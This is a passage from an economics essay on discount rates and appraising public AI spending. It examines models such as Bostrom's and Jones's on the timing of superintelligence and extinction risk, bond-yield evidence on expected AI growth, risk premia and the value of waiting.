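The view can also make delay look extremely costly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes such AI would cure disease and ageing. Without it, the paper assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, their risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching the AI kills everyone at once, a launch increases life expectancy when

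(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, for which there is no direct evidence. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let p be the risk of catastrophe now, s the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

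t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best time is now. Discounting later years of life at rate ρ changes m₀ + s to m₀ + ρ + s. The table applies the formula to the case where safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk of catastrophe if launched now | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
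| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Without discounting, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk falls to 19%. Waiting another year at that point would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but roughly 2% of the people who would have survived the launch would die in the meantime. If safety work removed only 1% of the risk a year, the best choice in the model would be to launch immediately at any risk below 69%, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

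Discounting favours a later AI launch because most of the extra years of life are centuries away. But in the same model, a higher discount rate can favour launching sooner if life after the launch would also be much better than life now, since impatient people want that better life quickly.

Bostrom adds that safety research would probably speed up once developers had the finished system to study. In many versions of his model, it is therefore best to move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before full release. People who are old, ill or poor gain most from an early launch, so giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay. Effective anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence would lengthen it, perhaps to 50 years, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely such medicine is.

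The model also accounts for risk aversion, since most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a value from health economics for how quickly extra years lose their appeal. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin toss, but would still accept about a 93% risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years instead of a certain 40. The adjustment seems far too weak to capture how people feel about a gamble with everybody's life.

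In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom makes a similar complaint. He expects most people would reject even a 1% chance of annihilation in exchange for living to 1,000, and says many care about future generations, whom the model leaves out. He is also troubled that Bostrom never mentions consent. Since requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, he would settle for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

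One reader commenting on an online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of ethics, and was working out what one part of a more complicated morality implies. He compared the analysis to advice for a patient who still makes the final decision about surgery. He also warns in the paper that the results do not justify any particular policy.

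That defence is reasonable, but it limits what a government can conclude from the research. The model shows that delay does harm, and that much of the harm falls on people who are already ill. The high level of risk it treats as acceptable comes from leaving out everyone not yet born and assuming an extraordinary benefit for everyone else.

### Counting harms over the same period

An official who counts AI's benefits in 2056 should also count any harms that last until then. At a 3% discount rate, the invented programme's £236m gain would disappear if the programme also lowered some people's wages by a total of just over £12m a year until the benefit arrived.

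People disagree much more when the period runs to thousands or millions of years. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted all possible future people and concluded that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. His conclusions in 2003 and 2026 differ so much largely because he changed whose lives he counted.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay in favour of faster AI development, argues that nobody can credibly predict the effects of AI policy over a billion years when experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30. It therefore concentrates on benefits and harms to people alive today. The essay also argues that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would be powerful enough to cure human diseases, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should also take the benefits seriously.

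On this basis the author would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one, on the grounds that nearly a billion people would die waiting. Bostrom's daily figure implies fewer deaths, about 620 million from all causes in ten years, and AI could not prevent all of them. But cutting the risk to some eight billion people by one percentage point would prevent about 80 million expected deaths, so rejecting the ten-year delay could still be better for people alive today.

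The best reply is that extinction is an unusually predictable long-term effect. The effects of most policies fade or mix with those of other events, but a country whose people have all died will still be empty in 500 years. The essay argues in response that AI systems might build a civilisation of their own, and that a delay might only postpone their takeover. The first argument will reassure only people who believe that AI lives could be worth as much as human ones. The second is stronger, since a pause that achieves nothing lasting has little long-term benefit to weigh against the harm it does.

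The argument about powerful AI shows only that the benefits and harms could both be very large, not which is more likely. A system that could cure cancer might never be used for that. A short horizon would also exclude many of the benefits that supporters of AI hope for. If forecasts for 20 or 30 years ahead are too unreliable to count, the £3bn in year 30 is doubtful as well.

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years has the same problem, because the model puts AI's danger at launch and then assumes centuries of safety. With an added 0.1% chance of a fatal catastrophe every year after launch, life expectancy would drop from 1,400 years to 583, but the acceptable risk at launch would fall only to 93%. At 1% a year, life expectancy would be 93 years and the acceptable risk 57%.

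### Harms that a later benefit may not justify

All these calculations assume that a large enough benefit can make up for any harm. Suppose a government could speed up medical AI by giving companies patients' records without their consent. At a 3% discount rate, a benefit of £10bn in year 30 would outweigh up to £4.12bn of harm to those patients now. Many people would object that the government has no right to make this trade, even if the benefit outweighs the harm.

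Economists have ways of including such objections. Manski cites a textbook by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz on the principle that the state should treat similar people alike. A government can see equal treatment as a usual result of maximising welfare, weigh it as a separate value, or use it as a limit on the policies it considers. It could treat privacy or the right to a fair trial in the same three ways. Officials who weigh privacy against other goals will give it up for a big enough gain, while those who treat it as a limit will rule out options that violate it before comparing the rest.

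Manski's own approach would also count people's moral beliefs as part of their welfare. If wrongful arrests outrage citizens, that outrage is a further harm of the policing system that causes the arrests. But this makes a person's protection depend on how much everyone else cares, and an unpopular minority most needs rights when others don't care.

Strict limits also cause problems, because some of them conflict. Manski describes research by Jeff Dominitz on police searches for drugs. If crime rates differ between racial groups, the police cannot detain the same share of innocent people in each group and also catch the same share of guilty people in each. Researchers have found similar conflicts in algorithms, so if a government demanded every kind of equal treatment from an AI system, it might be that no system could comply.

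Risk causes another difficulty, because any AI system that handles millions of benefit claims will wrongly refuse somebody, and a rule against ever risking a wrongful refusal would forbid human caseworkers too. Most workable limits therefore prohibit deliberate violations, or require that people can appeal and have mistakes corrected. Haggstrom's compromise on consent has a related weakness, since a right to refuse a deadly gamble does little for the minority if a majority can give it up for them.

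The distinction between harming people and failing to help them also matters. In Bostrom's model, a death caused by AI and a death that earlier AI could have prevented are equal losses. Most defenders of rights would say that it is worse for a government to expose people to a new danger than to be slow to fund a cure. A ban on AI research is harder to classify, because the state would be actively stopping someone else from finding the cure.

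A government that adopts a limit can still work out what it costs. If the invented programme depended on using medical records without consent, refusing it would mean giving up a net benefit of £236m at the current British rate. Ministers could publish that figure and still defend the refusal.

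## When AI changes the growth rate that the discount rate assumes

Many supporters of AI expect it to speed up growth across the economy. But the discount rate already includes a growth forecast. Britain's 3% rate is based on consumption per person rising by 1.5% a year. Analysts who predict an AI boom in a business case and then discount at 3% are using two incompatible forecasts.

With δ at 0.5% and μ at 1.25, growth of 1.5% gives a Ramsey discount rate of 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5%, or about 2.4%, before any adjustment for disasters or risk. If AI raised growth to 7%, the rate would be 0.5% + 1.25 × 7%, or 9.25%. The £3bn benefit in year 30 would then have a present value of £0.21bn instead of £1.48bn. The present value falls below the £1bn of harm once growth passes about 2.6%.

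At 7% growth, the average person would consume 7.6 times as much in year 30 as today, so an extra pound would matter little to them. Expecting AI to raise growth therefore lowers the present value of any single late benefit, whether it comes from AI, flood defences or new railways. The calculation doesn't count the growth itself as a benefit, because it assumes the growth will happen with or without the programme.

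### Benefits that grow with the economy

A fixed £3bn may be too pessimistic. A medicine that keeps people at work saves more when wages are higher, and richer people will pay more for an extra year of health. Suppose the benefit always makes up the same share of the economy, and let B be what that share would be worth today. The present value is then

B × (1 + g)^((1 − μ)t) / (1 + δ)^t

If μ is 1, growth drops out of the formula, because the benefit grows exactly as fast as the value of an extra pound falls. If μ is above 1, faster growth still lowers the present value.

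At 1.5% growth, a benefit of £3bn in year 30 is the same share of the economy as £1.92bn today. At 7% growth, that share would be £14.6bn in year 30. With μ at 1, the benefit's present value is about £1.65bn at either growth rate. With μ at 1.25, the present value falls from £1.48bn at 1.5% growth to about £1bn at 7%, roughly equal to the harm. With μ at 2, it would be less than £300m at 7% growth.

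### Projects too large for a discount rate

Present values work only for projects that are "marginal", meaning too small to change how much people value an extra pound. Ten identical marginal projects are worth ten times as much as one. Freeman and Groom test how far this holds using the example of a person who consumes £25,000 today and about £30,500 in ten years. They start with a project that pays £1 in year 10 and make it steadily larger.

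A project that pays £10,000, about a third of the person's consumption by then, is worth only 7,583 times as much as the £1 project if μ is 1, and 6,319 times as much if μ is 2. Each additional pound of the windfall matters less than the one before, and paying for it takes more and more out of today's budget. If μ is 2, the effective discount rate on the largest project is 9.09%, compared with 4.5% under the Ramsey rule.

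With μ again at 2, ordinary discounting overstates a benefit by more than 10% once the benefit exceeds 5.6% of consumption. Freeman and Groom conclude that even transformational projects will rarely be big enough for this to matter. They put the threshold for Britain at £77 trillion a year, which looks like a slip, since their own figures for consumption and the number of adults give about £77bn. The invented £3bn is still far below that, but an AI boom that added one percentage point to growth would pass the threshold in about six years.

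Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis for transformational projects, as they do for benefits more than 125 years away, and size is only one of their reasons. Such projects may change the growth rate itself, as many respondents to their survey pointed out. Governments can often expand or abandon the projects along the way, and the results of a major new technology may be too unpredictable for anyone to attach probabilities to them. In the survey, 57% of respondents opposed a special discount rate for these projects and 27% were in favour. Freeman and Groom acknowledge that departments may lack the staff for a fuller analysis, but reply that officials already put huge effort into estimating the costs and benefits of the largest projects, and that a crude conversion to present value wastes that effort.

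### Comparing the future with and without AI

An explicit welfare analysis forecasts consumption per person with and without AI, converts each year's consumption into welfare, and adds up that welfare across years, discounting only at δ. It needs no separate discount for growth because the conversion already allows for people getting richer.

The simplest case is log utility, where μ is 1 and welfare in a given year is the natural logarithm of consumption. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to growth from year 10 onwards. In any later year t, the logarithm of consumption is higher by 0.01 × (t − 10). Added up over all future years and discounted at δ, the gain is 0.01 × e^(−10δ)/δ². If consumption instead rose today by a fraction x and stayed higher forever, the gain would be ln(1 + x)/δ. The two are equal when

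x = exp(0.01 × e^(−10δ)/δ) − 1

With δ at 0.5%, x is about 570%, so the extra growth is worth as much as multiplying everyone's consumption by nearly seven, starting now. With δ at 3%, x is about 28%. People disagree on ethical grounds about which δ to use, and that choice changes x about twentyfold here, though it made only a modest difference to the invented programme.

The table shows how the result depends on two other assumptions. One column uses the British value of μ and assumes 1.5% growth without AI. The last column uses log utility again but assumes the extra growth stops in year 30, after which consumption stays about 22% higher than it would have been.

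| δ | Log utility, extra growth lasts forever | μ = 1.25, extra growth lasts forever | Log utility, extra growth ends in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 570% | 149% | 20% |
| 3% | 28% | 22% | 12% |

The two values of δ give different results mostly because the extra growth is assumed to last forever. That assumption can also make almost any harm look acceptable. On Freeman and Groom's figures, British adults consume about £1.1 trillion a year, so £1bn of harm spread across all of them is 0.09% of one year's consumption. With log utility and δ at 0.5%, a programme that caused this harm would be worthwhile if it permanently raised growth by two millionths of a percentage point. Nobody could detect such a small change, let alone forecast it. An official who receives a business case based on faster growth should therefore ask how long the extra growth will last and what evidence there is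 that this programme causes it.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The same method can include the possibility of human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for very fast growth. In the simplest version of the model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% but carries a probability h of killing everyone. The model treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, and survivors keep their higher consumption forever.

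To compare lives with growth, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000, so this value, v, starts at 6. Another year of AI gains growth of g and costs an expected h × v, so it is worth continuing as long as

v < g/h

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If h is 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. With log utility, v rises so slowly that consumption must first increase 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a cumulative 33% risk of extinction. With μ at 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, after 4.5 years and a 4% risk. With μ at Britain's 1.25, the same formula gives about 13 years and a 13% risk.

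Jones acknowledges that he made up the 1% figure. If h is 2%, society should stop using the AI when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, society should never switch it on, even with log utility.

A second version adds growth of 2% a year without AI and treats the danger as a one-time risk at the start. It also considers the possibility that AI halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. The figures for a μ of 1.25 come from applying Jones's formula to the British value.

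| μ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 40% | 32% | 49% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

The curvature of utility matters because any μ above 1 limits how good life can get. With μ at 2, a year's welfare in the model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so welfare is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite wealth. If consumption would otherwise stand still, nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death to move from 6 to 7. Ordinary growth would close much of that gap anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%. Log utility has no such limit, so a large enough fortune can justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason not to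 use log utility for such questions just because it simplifies the algebra.

Britain's μ of 1.25 implies that welfare can rise at most about two-thirds above today's level, and hence a much greater willingness to take risks than a μ of 2. Economists estimated that figure for ordinary changes in income, and no data can show how people would value 50 times today's consumption. The figure is therefore a weak basis for deciding whether to risk everyone's life, though it works well enough for appraising a bypass.

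Longer lives change the result because they avoid the ceiling. When μ is 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 5% to 29%, since a year of life gained directly offsets a year lost. Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also extends lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3%, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. As in Bostrom's model, nearly all the willingness to accept the risk comes from assuming that AI will greatly extend lives.

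People at different incomes would also answer differently. With μ at 2, v is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average. That person should accept some use of an AI with a 2% yearly risk of extinction, while the average American should refuse any. A single national answer hides this conflict, even though extinction would kill both people.

The first version leaves out growth without AI, which makes the gamble look better than it is. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post for people in the effective altruism movement, adds 2% ordinary growth. In one case this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15, and in another it means the AI should not be run at all. Jones also leaves out safety research that could lower the risk, and treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity,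 though many people would consider extinction much worse.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a wider set of futures, including one in which an AI takes control and people die out only later. They find that a government acting for all humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI if some risk always remained. That preference reverses only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the government would pay heavily for safety. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. This conclusion also depends on how much an extra pound spent on research reduces the danger, which is much harder to estimate than the value of reducing it.

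### What interest rates show about expected growth

The Ramsey rule can also describe how people save. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, and no reason if they expect humanity to be extinct by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher real (after-inflation) interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore argues that long-term real rates should rise if investors expect AI either to cause a boom, defined as growth above 30% a year, or to kill everyone. With δ at 0.5% and μ at 1.25, growth of 30% would imply a real rate of 38%.

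Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada to check whether growth and real interest rates move together. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years, but these periods overlap, so the data points are not fully independent evidence. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. When Chow and colleagues first published the argument, in an online post, 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly mistaken.

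Rates have since risen a lot. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year real yield had already passed 3% in August, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). Chinn (2026) finds in *Is It Real?* that most of this year's rise in ten-year rates is in real rates, so higher expected inflation explains little of it.

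These yields are still far too low for investors to be confident of a boom. Under the Ramsey rule, 2.91% corresponds to steady growth of about 1.9% a year. But the yields are compatible with a fair chance of a boom. Suppose investors see a one-in-five chance of 7% growth for 30 years and otherwise expect 1.5%. The 30-year rate would then be 3.0%, compared with 2.4% if they ruled the boom out. The difference is small because, as with declining discount rates, the richer future gets little weight in the average. Heavy government borrowing, for example, could also push yields to 3% even if investors saw no chance of an AI boom.

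Analysts disagree about why long-term bond yields have risen recently. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at ING attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and a larger share to inflation and government deficits. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank also sees a possible sign of an AI productivity boom, according to *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026). *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) points instead to the large volume of bonds that AI companies and governments are selling. Companies that borrow to build data centres can push up rates even if investors doubt that the data centres will make people richer.

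Studies of how bonds react to AI news give little support to the growth explanation. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural rate of interest, which is the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. By many estimates, this rate has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch took four estimates of the rate and added up how much each changed over the three-day periods around major AI releases. The totals should be positive if AI news were driving the increase, but all four were negative, with declines of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points.

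Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also found that some long-term yields fell around 30 AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. These yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a standard model, this would mean that each release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by about 0.1 percentage points, though neither is an obvious response to good news about AI progress.

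A better explanation may be that the gains from AI will be unequal. If they go mainly to shareholders, everyone else may want safe savings and bid up bond prices, which lowers yields. In the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. But in an earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to own wealth before AI arrives, which raises one-year rates to 10–16%. Andrews and Farboodi also mention work by Wachter and Wachter, who infer high but very uncertain growth expectations from technology companies' investment. Because the models predict opposite effects on interest rates, neither low nor high bond yields are enough to establish what investors expect from AI.

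Central bankers also disagree. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who expects AI to raise the natural rate by increasing investment and reducing saving. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

Bond yields still matter for public appraisal, whatever causes them to move, because Freeman and Groom based their safe rate partly on British bond yields. If those yields settled one percentage point higher and the Treasury raised its standard rate to match, the rate would go from 3% to 4%, and the invented programme would fail. Reviews are due only every five years, so even a sudden change in growth in 2028 might not affect the rate until 2031.

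## How uncertainty about the benefits enters the sum

So far we have assumed that the invented programme is certain to deliver its £3bn. No forecast of AI's effects in the 2050s is that reliable, and a common response is to raise the discount rate "because AI is risky". "Risky" can mean that the benefit may never come, that it may come mainly when people are already rich and need it least, or that nobody knows the odds. Only the second is a reason to raise the discount rate.

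### The chance that a benefit never comes

If a benefit might not arrive, analysts should use its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A 50% chance of £3bn has an expected value of £1.5bn. Discounted at 3%, its present value is £618m, so the programme loses £382m. The programme breaks even only if the chance of success is at least 81%.

Adding a margin to the discount rate is a poor way to account for uncertainty, as Parfit objected. Raising the rate from 3% to 4% cuts the present value of a benefit in year 30 by 25%, as if it had a one-in-four chance of failing. The same margin cuts a benefit in year 10 by 9% and one in year 60 by 44%. This suits a risk that recurs every year, such as a rival technology making the project obsolete, but not doubt about whether a drug works.

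Adding a margin to the discount rate can also count the same doubt twice. Suppose analysts see a 10% chance of failure and lower the benefit to £2.7bn. At a 3% discount rate, the programme still gains £112m. If a colleague then raises the rate to 4% to account for the same chance of failure, the programme loses £168m.

British guidance long encouraged this mistake. From 2003, its 1% allowance for catastrophic risk included the risk that new technology would make a project obsolete. Freeman and Groom trace the 1% figure to four papers. Three used people's yearly chance of dying, and the fourth used the perceived risk of humanity ending within a century, so none measured how often public projects become obsolete. Freeman and Groom recommend including obsolescence in the expected benefits, with its own probability.

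They take the same view of optimism bias, the tendency of officials to expect too much of their own projects. Optimism bias is a mistake about outcomes or their odds, and the Green Book already tells analysts to correct it by lowering the estimated benefits and lengthening the timetable. The discount rate therefore doesn't need to reflect it, though some officials wanted it to.

### Benefits that arrive when people are already rich

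Suppose that by year 30 the average person will consume either twice as much as today or only 25% more, with equal probability. A "boom" programme pays £6bn in the richer future and nothing in the poorer one, while a "slump" programme does the reverse. Both have an expected benefit of £3bn, but the slump programme is worth more because, with μ at 1.25, an extra pound is worth 1.8 times as much in the poorer future.

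The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that would be worth as much as the uncertain benefit. If b is the benefit, c is consumption per person and E means the average across possible futures, it is

E[b × c^(−μ)] / E[c^(−μ)]

This gives £2.14bn for the boom programme and £3.86bn for the slump programme. Analysts then discount those sums at the rate for safe benefits, which is 2% in Britain. Subtracting the £1bn of harm leaves a net gain of £183m for the boom programme and £1.13bn for the slump programme.

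An analyst could instead keep the expected £3bn and change the discount rate. The rate would be about 1.15 percentage points above the safe rate for the boom programme and about 0.85 points below it for the slump programme. The two methods give the same answer, but an analyst who combines them by discounting the £2.14bn at 3% counts the same risk twice. Certainty equivalents were the preferred method in the 2023 version of the American guidance. Freeman and Groom see no theoretical reason to favour either method, but would keep the adjustment in the discount rate because British officials and private companies already do so.

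Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that governments need no risk premium, because millions of taxpayers each bear a tiny share of a project's risk. Their proof requires the project's returns to be unrelated to taxpayers' other income. An AI boom fits that condition poorly, because it would affect most people's incomes at the same time.

Ordinary ups and downs in the economy justify only a small premium. In one example from Freeman and Groom, the premium is at most 0.22% for a project expected to yield £100m in ten years, with a 95% chance of yielding between £50m and £150m. They then add a 2% chance that consumption falls by about half over the decade. With μ at 1, a project that loses £200m in the collapse should be discounted at 3%, and one that yields £500m in the collapse at about 1.65%.

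Their models of social welfare suggest a premium of about 0.5% for the average public project, well below the 1.9% they drew from financial markets. The 1% premium in the British rate lies between the two and is close to what the experts in their survey recommended. Over 30 years, a 1% premium makes an expected £3bn equivalent to a guaranteed £2.24bn.

Freeman and Groom recommend a premium of −0.5% for "social insurance" projects, which help most when the whole country is in serious trouble, such as preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. This would make the discount rate 1.5% for the first 30 years and raise the invented programme's gain from £236m to £919m. Departments would need the Treasury's permission to use the lower rate.

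### Which AI spending fits which premium

Public money for data centres or cheap computing power will probably pay off best if AI succeeds and makes the country richer, so its premium should be the standard 1% or higher. In the review's survey, 92% of the academic experts wanted premiums to vary by project, but only 25% of government respondents agreed. Norway let officials vary the rate with risk from 1999 to 2014, then stopped, partly because sectors applied the rule inconsistently. Freeman and Groom would allow a special premium only where the evidence is good. Most AI infrastructure would therefore get 1% by default, which could overstate its benefits.

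The lower rate would suit a system that detects engineered viruses, or backup payment networks that keep working through an AI-assisted cyberattack. It would also suit AI safety research aimed at preventing a national disaster. Research that mostly makes commercial chatbots more reliable would bring its benefits in a boom, so it should get the standard premium. The right rate for AI hurricane forecasts is less obvious. They are most useful in a disaster, but a hurricane that devastates one coast may hardly change national consumption, on which the premium depends.

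A retraining fund for displaced workers is harder to classify. People would need it most if AI replaced many jobs, when average consumption might be rising fast. Judged by average consumption, the fund's benefits come in good times and should be discounted at a higher rate, even though the people it helps have just become poorer. Giving more weight to their gains would correct this, but changing the discount rate would not.

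Classifying a project as insurance raises the present value of a benefit in year 30 by 55%, so departments have an incentive to classify projects this way. Freeman and Groom warn against such gaming.

### How far forecasts of AI growth differ

Expected values require probabilities, and economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise output. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated, from the tasks AI could perform, that it would raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the addition to American GDP at between 5 and 58 percentage points by 2030. The two measures differ because GDP also rises when companies install more equipment, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

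Wachter and Wachter start from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155bn in 2022, and the paper puts their total for 2024 to 2027 at $2,452bn, based partly on forecasts. Profit-seeking companies should keep buying equipment until the last dollar spent only just earns the required return. In the model, the amount of equipment they want rises in proportion to its productivity, so Wachter and Wachter can infer from the spending how large a rise in productivity the companies believe has taken place.

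The paper assumes that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If the $155bn in 2022 only replaced that loss, the companies started with $620bn of equipment. Let m be the number of times productivity has multiplied. Over four years the companies replace the first year's wear, expand their stock to m times its old size, and then replace wear on the larger stock for three years:

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × m)

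This gives an m of about 2.7. AI makes up only about 3% of the economy in the model, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP.

The higher figures come from possible further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump in each of 2029 and 2030. One more jump would bring the addition to GDP to 20%, and two would bring it to 58%. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty. The investment data therefore support the 5% figure much more directly than the 20% or 58%.

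Even the 5% depends on companies being right about how much to invest. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, or a race in which each company builds for customers that only one of them can win. But cautious managers may also be investing too little. The technology could still succeed even if some of the spending is wasted. Americans eventually abandoned about 63% of their peak railway mileage, but only decades after the building boom, and GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Acemoglu's estimate has a different weakness, since he made it before most of the recent investment and several generations of AI models.

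Suppose the benefit of the invented programme varies with AI's contribution to GDP, and that £3bn corresponds to the 20% case. The benefit would then be £0.8bn in the 5% case and £8.9bn in the 58% case. With the paper's probabilities, the expected benefit is £3.9bn and the programme gains £616m. More than half of the expected benefit comes from the 58% case, which has only a one-in-four chance.

People would also be richest in that case, and allowing for this lowers the £3.9bn to a certainty equivalent of £3.4bn. The expected benefit falls much further, to £2bn, if Acemoglu's estimate is given as much weight as the other three cases together, and the programme then loses £170m. An official would therefore do better to examine the growth forecast than to argue over the risk premium.

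Wachter and Wachter also calculate how such uncertain growth would affect rates of return. If investors are fairly cautious, the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point. The equity premium, the extra return investors require from shares, rises by about three points, because shares would pay off best in an AI boom.

The three-point rise applies only once AI dominates the economy. At AI's 2030 share of the economy, the equity premium rises by 0.03 to 0.6 points. If the British discount rate rose by the combined increase in the safe rate and the premium, it would be about 3.2% in the mildest case, and the invented programme would still gain £163m. In the most extreme case, the rate would be nearly 4.2%, and the programme would lose £117m.

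### When nobody knows the odds

For some events, no one can give meaningful probabilities or even list all the possible outcomes. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Freeman and Groom give catastrophic AI disruption as a possible example, along with nuclear war and asteroid strikes. They call discounting "toothless" in such cases, because without probabilities no one can calculate the expected benefit to discount.

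One alternative is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst mistake would cost least. If the government approves the invented programme and the benefit never comes, the mistake costs £1bn. If it rejects a programme that would have worked, the mistake costs £236m. The rule therefore favours rejection, whatever the estimated odds of success.

But the answer depends heavily on which outcomes analysts include. If they add a future with a £10bn benefit, rejection could cost £3.12bn and the rule favours approval, even if that future is extremely unlikely. Adding a worse disaster could reverse the decision again.

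Freeman and Groom think people too often call odds unknowable when they are only hard to estimate, and would accept that description in very few cases. That seems right for most AI benefits. Analysts have no record from which to estimate the odds of human extinction, but they can study how often new drugs pass trials or how quickly firms adopt software, and a rough probability based on such evidence is better than none.

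### The value of waiting

A government may not have to decide immediately. Suppose the invented programme has a 50% chance of success, and five years of outside research will show for certain whether it would work. The government can wait for the results, then approve the programme only if they show it would work. The harm would then fall in year 5 and the benefit in year 35.

If the news is good, the programme is worth £236m in year 5, or £204m when discounted to today at 3%. The chance of good news is 50%, so waiting is worth £102m. Approving now loses £382m, and rejecting the programme permanently is worth nothing. The £102m is the option value, which is what the government gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more.

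| Chance of success | Approve now | Wait five years and approve only on good news |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −£382m | +£102m |
| 81% | +£1m | +£165m |
| 90% | +£112m | +£183m |
| 97% | +£199m | +£197m |
| 100% | +£236m | +£204m |

Approving now is better than waiting only when the chance of success is above about 97%. Between 81% and 97%, the programme has a positive net present value, but the government should still wait. An ordinary appraisal that compares approval only with rejection would miss this.

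More uncertainty can make waiting more valuable. If the programme has an even chance of yielding £6bn or nothing, its expected benefit is still £3bn and approving it now is still worth £236m. But waiting is worth £635m, because the government can then approve the programme only if it will yield £6bn.

The value of waiting depends heavily on how reliable the research is. With an initial 50% chance of success, the value of waiting falls from £102m to £48m if the research is right nine times out of ten. If it is right only four times out of five, waiting has no value, because a favourable result would raise the chance of success to 80%, just below what the programme needs to break even.

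Waiting also fails if the government can learn only by deploying the AI, because the chance of success would still be 50% after five years. The government could run a pilot instead. Suppose it approves a tenth of the programme now, learns within five years whether the AI works, and approves the rest if it does. The pilot loses £38m on average, but the chance to expand is worth £92m, so the plan gains about £53m. On these assumptions, a pilot is worthwhile if it covers less than about 21% of the programme.

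Small pilots can mislead. A hospital trial may show whether an AI system reads scans accurately, but not what happens to wages when every hospital buys one. AI systems also change quickly, so evidence about a 2026 system may be of little use to an official choosing one in 2031.

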